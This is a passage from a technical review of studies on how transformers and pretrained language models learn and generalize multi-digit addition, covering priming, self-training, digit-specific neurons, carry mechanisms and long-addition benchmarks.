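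Six-layer transformers scored about 1 or lower in every format. They scored 0.28 when the model wrote out running totals after the list, which means a single model needed more than three times as much data as all the separate models together. Recurrent networks, which update a memory after each number, scored far above 1 in the formats that suited them. The models with high scores were also the ones that generalized to longer lists.

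Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers largely learn a separate solution for each length, but their figures suggest that a transformer can reuse a step within one length. With running totals and lists of exactly ten numbers modulo 100, the transformer needed about 1,900 training lists. Each step adds one of 100 possible numbers to one of 100 possible totals, so these lists covered at most 19% of the combinations at any one step. The transformer needed 2,500 lists when each had five numbers and 1,600 when each had 30. If it had learned each step separately, longer lists would not have reduced the number it needed, so the steps probably shared some of what it learned.

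How the model finds each number it adds could explain why the sharing stopped at a single length. The running totals come after the list, so the distance from each total back to the number it needs depends on the list's length. A model could use one adding step for all lengths and still need data from each length to learn where to find the numbers.

### From three-digit to six-digit addition

Kruthoff applied priming to addition. Two-layer encoders trained only on three-digit sums reached at best about 20% accuracy on six-digit sums. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the 150,150 three-digit ones raised this to 93%. The column rule has 200 cases, and 100 sums can include at most half of them in the thousands column. A separate copy of the rule that had only memorised its examples therefore could not have done so well, although one that interpolated between them might have.

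The primed model's heads attended to matching digits in all six columns, and did so more sharply than the unprimed model's heads. As in the three-digit models, the first layer separated columns whose digits sum to 10 or more from the rest, and the second layer separated columns that receive a carry.

In the three-digit models, the final MLP added the carried 1. In the primed model, however, switching off that MLP reduced accuracy on most sums but not on carrying sums in the three new columns, where carrying depended on a head in the first layer. Kruthoff thinks the model extended the structure it had built for three-digit sums, but the ablations suggest that it carried somewhat differently in the new columns, which is evidence against one fully shared routine.

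Fine-tuning gives a better comparison because it starts from an existing model. Kruthoff fine-tuned the unprimed model on 500 six-digit sums, starting from halfway through its original training, when its heads already attended to the correct digits in all six columns. It reached 94% accuracy on six-digit sums and 97% on three-digit ones. The attention patterns stayed much the same but became clearer. One head in each of the two layers fetched information from the column to the right both before and after fine-tuning.

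The fine-tuned model therefore seems to have kept and improved parts it already had. Kruthoff also reports that the norm of the weights, a measure of their overall size, changed by only 0.2%. This is weaker evidence, since individual weights can change a lot without affecting the norm.

Priming was much less effective in decoders. With 500 six-digit examples, accuracy on six-digit sums rose to only 59%, and accuracy on three-digit sums fell.

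### Longer training on a related task

A model can also learn to add longer numbers from long examples of a different task. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained six-layer decoders with rotary encoding on reversed addition and a related task at the same time. The related task had longer inputs:

| Longest sums in training | Related task and its longest inputs | Longer sums |
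|---|---|---|
| 16 digits | Adding without carries, and marking where carries arrive; 32 digits | Improved |
| 16 digits | Reversed subtraction; 32 digits | Improved |
| 8 digits | Multiplication with written steps; 16 digits | Improved |
| 16 digits | None | Failed |

For 653 + 049, the first of these tasks gives 692, and the second marks the tens and the hundreds. In the best runs, the model could often add numbers as long as those in the related task. Long inputs alone were not enough, since the task of copying the first operand did not help.

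The improvement was unreliable. Five models that differed only in their initial weights gave noticeably different results. Accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits rose and fell during training, and accuracy on longer sums stayed low. When Cai and colleagues varied the two tasks' input lengths, transfer was strongest if the longer inputs were at most twice the length of the shorter ones.

These results are evidence that models share circuits between tasks, but not necessarily between columns. Adding without carries trains the digit sum in columns 17 to 32, and marking carries trains the carry in the same columns. A model with a separate circuit for each column could learn both parts from these tasks and use them in ordinary addition.

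Cai and colleagues also checked whether the two tasks used the same attention heads. At several points in training, they compared the tasks' attention patterns and how much accuracy each task lost when they switched off each head. In the arithmetic pairs, the tasks became more similar on both measures as the accuracy gap between them narrowed, and the researchers describe the correlations as strong. In string tasks, such as reversing text, only the effects of switching off heads became more similar as the gap narrowed. Neither measure showed this pattern when the related task was copying the first operand.

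A correlation of this kind doesn't establish that shared heads caused the improvement, since both could result from something else that changes during training. Comparing how much accuracy drops when a head is removed can also mislead, because a model that already fails at a task can't get much worse. The tasks may then look different even if they use the same heads. These comparisons also leave out the MLPs, which could contain separate copies of the column rule.

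Pretraining on ordinary text and code had a similar benefit. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from several stages of the pretraining of SmolLM-360M, a small language model. Later checkpoints generalized better to longer reversed sums, although the model could barely do this task before fine-tuning.

### Training on the model's own answers

Lee and colleagues extended reversed addition to 100 digits by repeatedly training a model on its own answers, a method they compare to automated priming. Each round added sums one digit longer, but they found that the number of digits beyond its training data that the model could handle with over 99% accuracy kept increasing.

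The model had never seen digits in columns beyond its current training length, so separate copies of the addition circuit for each column could not explain this growing margin. The result might differ from that of Jelassi and colleagues' priming because the self-improving model trained on every length up to its current limit, which would make it harder to rely on features of one length.

For sums in ordinary order, the model's answers had to be filtered before it trained on them. Without filtering, the accuracy of a model first trained on up to ten digits collapsed after a few rounds, because each round's mistakes became training data for the next. The wrong answers were often too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers much shorter than the longest one in the same batch, without checking whether any were correct. After 60 rounds, accuracy was above 98% on sums of up to 70 digits.

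Multiplication needed stricter filtering. The researchers trained five models and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. For products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, this raised the share of correct answers from 31% to 93.3%. With this filter and the length filter combined, the models progressed from five-digit to nine-digit factors with nearly perfect accuracy.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for self-training on tasks that track a state through a series of changes. In some of these tasks, several changes can lead from one state to another, and a model trained on short inputs generalizes only to a fixed multiple of its training length. Repeatedly doubling the length and training on the model's own answers extends this range. Carrying is a different kind of task, because a column can set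 the carry to 0 or 1 regardless of its previous value.

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, had little or no success with direct self-improvement on addition. Their model started with sums of three to seven digits, written in ordinary order, and each round lengthened the sums by two digits. They then built the training answers from shorter sums. To label 1133 + 2244, for example, the model adds 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, and a program joins the results to give 3377.

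This method fails when a carry crosses from one block to the next. For 1160 + 2245, it gives 33105 instead of 3405. When Shin and colleagues left such wrong answers in the training data, accuracy improved at first and then fell. After they removed the wrong answers, the model learned to add numbers of up to 23 digits.

The filtered model also solved test sums with a carry across the block boundary, although the filter had removed all such examples from the new training data. Shin and colleagues suggest that it may have applied carrying to new digit positions, which would be column transfer. But the filter rejects only carries across a sum's own boundary, and a column at the boundary in one sum may be inside a block in another, so the model could have learned to carry in that column from other sums. A stricter test would remove every training sum with a carry into one chosen column, however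 the sum was divided, and then check whether the model could still carry there.

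## Digit-specific neurons in pretrained language models

General language models learn to add from whatever sums occur in their training text, without padding, reversed answers or position IDs that line up the columns. Several seem to have separate copies of the digit-addition routine for different positions. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) found that different MLP neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds of an answer. But most of the models it studied write a three-digit number as a single token, which makes separate neurons hard to avoid. Models that write one digit at a time are a better test of reuse, but there is much less evidence about them.

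### Sorting neurons by column

Baeumel and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all without instruction tuning. Each prompt contained a solved sum followed by an unsolved one, as in "157 + 431 = 588; 347 + 231 =". All operands and answers had three digits, and no sum required carrying. The models got at least 98.5% of these sums right.

To find the neurons for a column, the researchers calculated a Fisher score for every neuron in the layers where the answer takes shape. For the units, the calculation works like this:

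1. Sort 1,000 sums into classes by their two units digits. For example, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 belong to the same class because both have 7 and 1 in the units.
2. Measure how much the neuron's average activation differs between classes.
3. Divide this by how much its activation varies within classes.

A score near 0 means the units digits have almost no effect on the neuron. A score above 1 means they account for more than half of its variation. The researchers scored neurons for the tens and hundreds digits in the same way, and assigned a neuron to a column if its score for that column was above a threshold. They tried thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 and report the ones that worked best in later experiments. For addition in Llama 3 8B, these were 0.6 for units, 0.5 for tens and 0.9 for hundreds.

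Together, the resulting groups contained 60.3% of the MLP neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B. They overlapped by less than 2% at thresholds of 0.7 and above, but the thresholds used for the units and tens groups were lower.

The Fisher score itself keeps the overlap small. The columns in these sums vary independently, so the more of a neuron's variation one column explains, the less the others can explain. If a neuron scores 0.7 for two columns, those two together must explain more than 80% of its variation. A neuron that responded equally to all three columns could score at most about 0.5 for each, so it would probably be left out of every group. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding shared neurons, and the low overlap is weak evidence that there are none.

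### Changing one digit of the answer

Patching provides better evidence that the groups have different functions. Baeumel and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on 261 + 512 = 773 and recorded the activations of its units neurons. When they put these values into the same neurons during 347 + 231, the answer changed from 578 to 573. Only the units digit changed, and it matched the units digit of 773.

They repeated this with 200 pairs of sums for each column. The sums in each pair had the same first operand, but their second operands differed in every digit. The table shows how often patching changed the answer in exactly the intended way.

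| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Patching each group of neurons mostly affected its own digit. Patching the hundreds neurons of Llama 3 8B raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.23% to 45.79%, while no other mixture of the two sums' digits gained more than about 5 percentage points. But the probability of the original answer fell by 77 points, so about 25 points went to answers that weren't such a mixture. For the units neurons, about 30 points went to such answers. Each group clearly influences its own digit, but patching it often disrupts the calculation as well.

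The models also used mostly different neurons for addition and subtraction. Among the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B, the two operations shared on average 19% for the units digit, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds. In the small models that Quirke and colleagues analyzed, by contrast, the same attention heads produced both digit sums and digit differences.

### Carries do not follow the digit

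Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the digit neurons also supply the outgoing carry by patching the units neurons from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231, which equals 578. In the first sum, 7 + 5 gives a 2 and a carry. The patch raised the probability of 572, which has the new digit without the carry, much more than that of 582, which has both. Patching the tens neurons from 347 + 482 likewise favoured 528 over 628. Llama 3 8B therefore seems to compute carries largely outside these groups.

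In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) notes that nobody has found a circuit in a language model that changes a digit correctly and updates the carry. Dalton looked for carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct while it wrote out its working. Probes could read the carries from the model's activations, but in 64 pairs of sums with opposite carries, patching the activations just before the relevant column never produced the predicted answer. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap succeeded in 12.5% of cases in the final version of the model. Until researchers can reliably move a carry from one sum to another, they can't test whether a carry from one column would work in a different one.

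### What tokenization explains

A model that writes one digit per token can run the same neurons once for each column. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 can't do this for a three-digit answer such as "578", because they write it as one token and have to compute all three digits at the equals sign before it.

Each neuron has only one activation at that token, so it can't separately represent the results of 7 + 1, 4 + 3 and 3 + 2. A later layer could handle another column, but it has its own weights. The model therefore needs different neurons, or at least different combinations of neurons, for the three digits. We would expect this even if training strongly favoured reuse, so the separate groups in these models are little evidence that training doesn't favour reuse.

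Reuse could still happen from one token to the next. If a model writes 578,347 as the tokens "578" and "347", the neurons that produce the last digit of a token could produce both the 8 in the thousands place and the 7 in the units place. Such a model would have three copies of the digit routine, each handling every third column. Baeumel and colleagues used only three-digit numbers, so their experiments don't test this.

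### Models that write one digit at a time

Gemma 2 9B is the informative case, because it writes each digit as a separate token. The results for it cover only the first digit of the answer. When the model is about to write the hundreds digit, its neurons look quite different from Llama's:

- The hundreds group contains 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons in an average layer, and it remains large up to the final layer.
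- The tens group is large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrinks drastically.
- There is no units group, because no neuron is sensitive enough to the units digits.

Patching the hundreds group raised the probability of the other sum's hundreds digit by roughly 87 to 92 percentage points. Baeumel and colleagues call this test somewhat trivial because it replaces most of the MLP. They suggest that the tens group computes whether a carry will arrive, which fits the one-column lookahead described earlier.

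These neurons might serve whichever digit the model is about to write, rather than the hundreds digit specifically. The groups for different digits are probably too large to be completely separate. If the tens group also contained at least 70% of the layer's neurons when the model was about to write the tens digit, the two groups would share at least 40% of the layer. Patching activations from one column into another would show whether the shared neurons compute the same function in both.

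Qwen3-4B, another model with single-digit tokens, provides some evidence from several columns. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had it add three ten-digit numbers and examined its final-layer vectors as it wrote the fifth digit of the answer. The vectors formed ten clusters, one for each possible output digit. Each cluster was subdivided by the incoming carry, which can be 0, 1 or 2 with three operands. They found qualitatively similar patterns at other positions away from the ends of the answer.

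The ten clusters would probably appear even without a shared routine, because the same output weights convert the final vector into a digit at every token. Vectors for the same digit therefore have to be similar. The division by carry is more informative, because the output doesn't require it. Researchers could test whether the columns represent carries in the same way by training a probe on one column and applying it to another.

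Wen and colleagues also propose that the model estimates carries on a continuous scale. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The estimate for the carry into the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to the correct carry of 1. In their data, mistakes were most common when this estimate was close to a whole number, where a small error changes the carry. When they used probes to read the column total and the carry from the model and recombined them, 86.7% of digits were correct. Replacing the probed carry with the true one raised this to 96.0%, but replacing the probed column total with the true one raised it to only 90.5%, so the model evidently represents column totals more reliably than carries.

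A model could apply this kind of estimate in every column, since it depends only on the digits to the right of that column. But the estimate differs from the carry step of the column rule, which needs only the finished carry from the neighbouring column.

### Accounts without a column routine

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models add using a "bag of heuristics", an account that doesn't involve columns. In Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, they found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. Many of the neurons that Baeumel and colleagues assigned to columns may therefore respond to digits without contributing much to the answer.

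Each of the important neurons responds to a simple pattern in the operands or the result. One in Llama 3 8B is most active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons raise the scores of answers with other properties, and together they make 158 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the top neurons for each operation to at least one type of pattern.

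If this is the whole mechanism, the model has no digit routine to reuse. A neuron for results from 150 to 180 depends on the hundreds and tens together, so it would not help add the thousands. Baeumel and colleagues think that some heuristics may instead be parts of the digit circuits they identified. Whether a result is even depends only on its units digit, and they found a neuron for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. This explanation works less well for ranges that depend on more than one digit, such as 150 to 180.

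In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99 as a shape they call a generalized helix. It combines a straight line for a number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The models add by combining positions on these circles, much like moving the hand of a clock. For 3 + 9, moving 9 steps on from 3 around the circle with period 10 leads to 2, the units digit of 12.

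The model does a similar computation on every circle, but it isn't reusing a digit routine across columns. The circles represent whole numbers, and their periods don't correspond one-to-one with columns. The model also doesn't need to carry from the units to the tens, because the circle with period 100 already represents the total of both columns. This could work well for numbers that fit into one token, but a longer sum would need an additional way to connect its tokens.

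In a third account, summarized by Baeumel and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path to estimate the size of the result and another to find its last digit. For a sum such as 53 + 49, the first might indicate a number close to 100 and the second a final 2, which together give 102. The two paths do different jobs, so they are not copies of one routine. The finding is not evidence that the last-digit path also works in other columns, though in principle it could.

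*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports similar features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including one neuron that follows the units digit of a sum and another that follows the tens digit. The operands ranged from 0 to 99, so each answer again fit in one token. These accounts may all be partly right about short sums, but they do not explain how a model adds numbers that span many tokens.

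### Long addition in current models

Mohsenvand (2026) reports the newest measurements in *Sketchpad*, from tests of ten language models on 31 October 2026. Each model received 20 sums at each length. Nearly all the models, including every one in the table, could reason in text before answering, and the setup lists no tools. The table shows how many of the 20 sums each model got right.

| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
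|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The best models therefore add 100-digit numbers reliably and usually get 1,000-digit sums right. Many failures lower in the table happened because the model reached its 32,768-token limit before answering. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 failed, they gave complete answers with 1 to 637 wrong digits.

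These scores don't show what a model can do without written steps, because a model that works through a long sum in text can split it into short pieces and run the same weights on each. It could do this with any method that works for short numbers, including a bag of heuristics.

Errors are more informative when models give only the answer. *AI-rithmetic*, a paper by Google researchers, required this in its tests of mostly 2025 models on numbers of up to 100 digits. Apart from mistakes with carries, the most common errors were misalignments, in which at least the first six digits of the wrong answer matched the sum with one operand shifted sideways. In these cases the models added correctly but used the wrong digits, like the imagined Model A. The most common shift was three digits for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o and one digit for the Gemini and Gemma models, which in each case appears to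 be the length of one token.

GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. At other lengths, the last token of each number contains only one or two digits. Models that use single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so using such tokens does not fully solve the problem.

A model might also change its method with the length of the numbers. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) derives a formula for how accuracy falls as a task gets longer. The formula assumes that small errors in attention accumulate, and it has two adjustable parameters, one for the amount of noise and one for the number of plausible wrong tokens. It fitted addition by Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro to follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, the formula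 fitted its results too. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model otherwise uses different algorithms at different lengths, which would limit how far any one routine carries over to other lengths.

Mohsenvand also built a system that makes a language model reuse one routine. It shows Qwen3.5-0.8B one column at a time, as a picture of the two digits and the incoming carry. The model gives the column's total, and ordinary software records it and moves to the next column. There are only 242 possible pictures, because the carry is present or absent and each digit can be blank or any of ten values. After training a small set of added weights, Mohsenvand checked the model's answer for every picture. If the software is correct, this guarantees correct sums of any length, and the system got all 100 test sums right.

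The unmodified model got none of the ten-digit sums right. When Mohsenvand showed it the pictures for addition and the other operations, it passed only 12 of 2,446. So finding the digits for the model was not enough, although it might have done better with columns written as text. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent instead wrote adders directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models. The adders made no errors on numbers of 1 to 30 digits, even though the agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits. Both results show that a pretrained model can be given a reliable adder, but they don't show that pretraining produces one.

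None of the circuit studies described here covers GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Apart from the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they examined open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. Mohsenvand found that interventions inside the modified Qwen3.5-0.8B could not change its output digit up to layer 15 but almost always could after layer 20. That model was built to add one column at a time, and the analysis covers only one such step.
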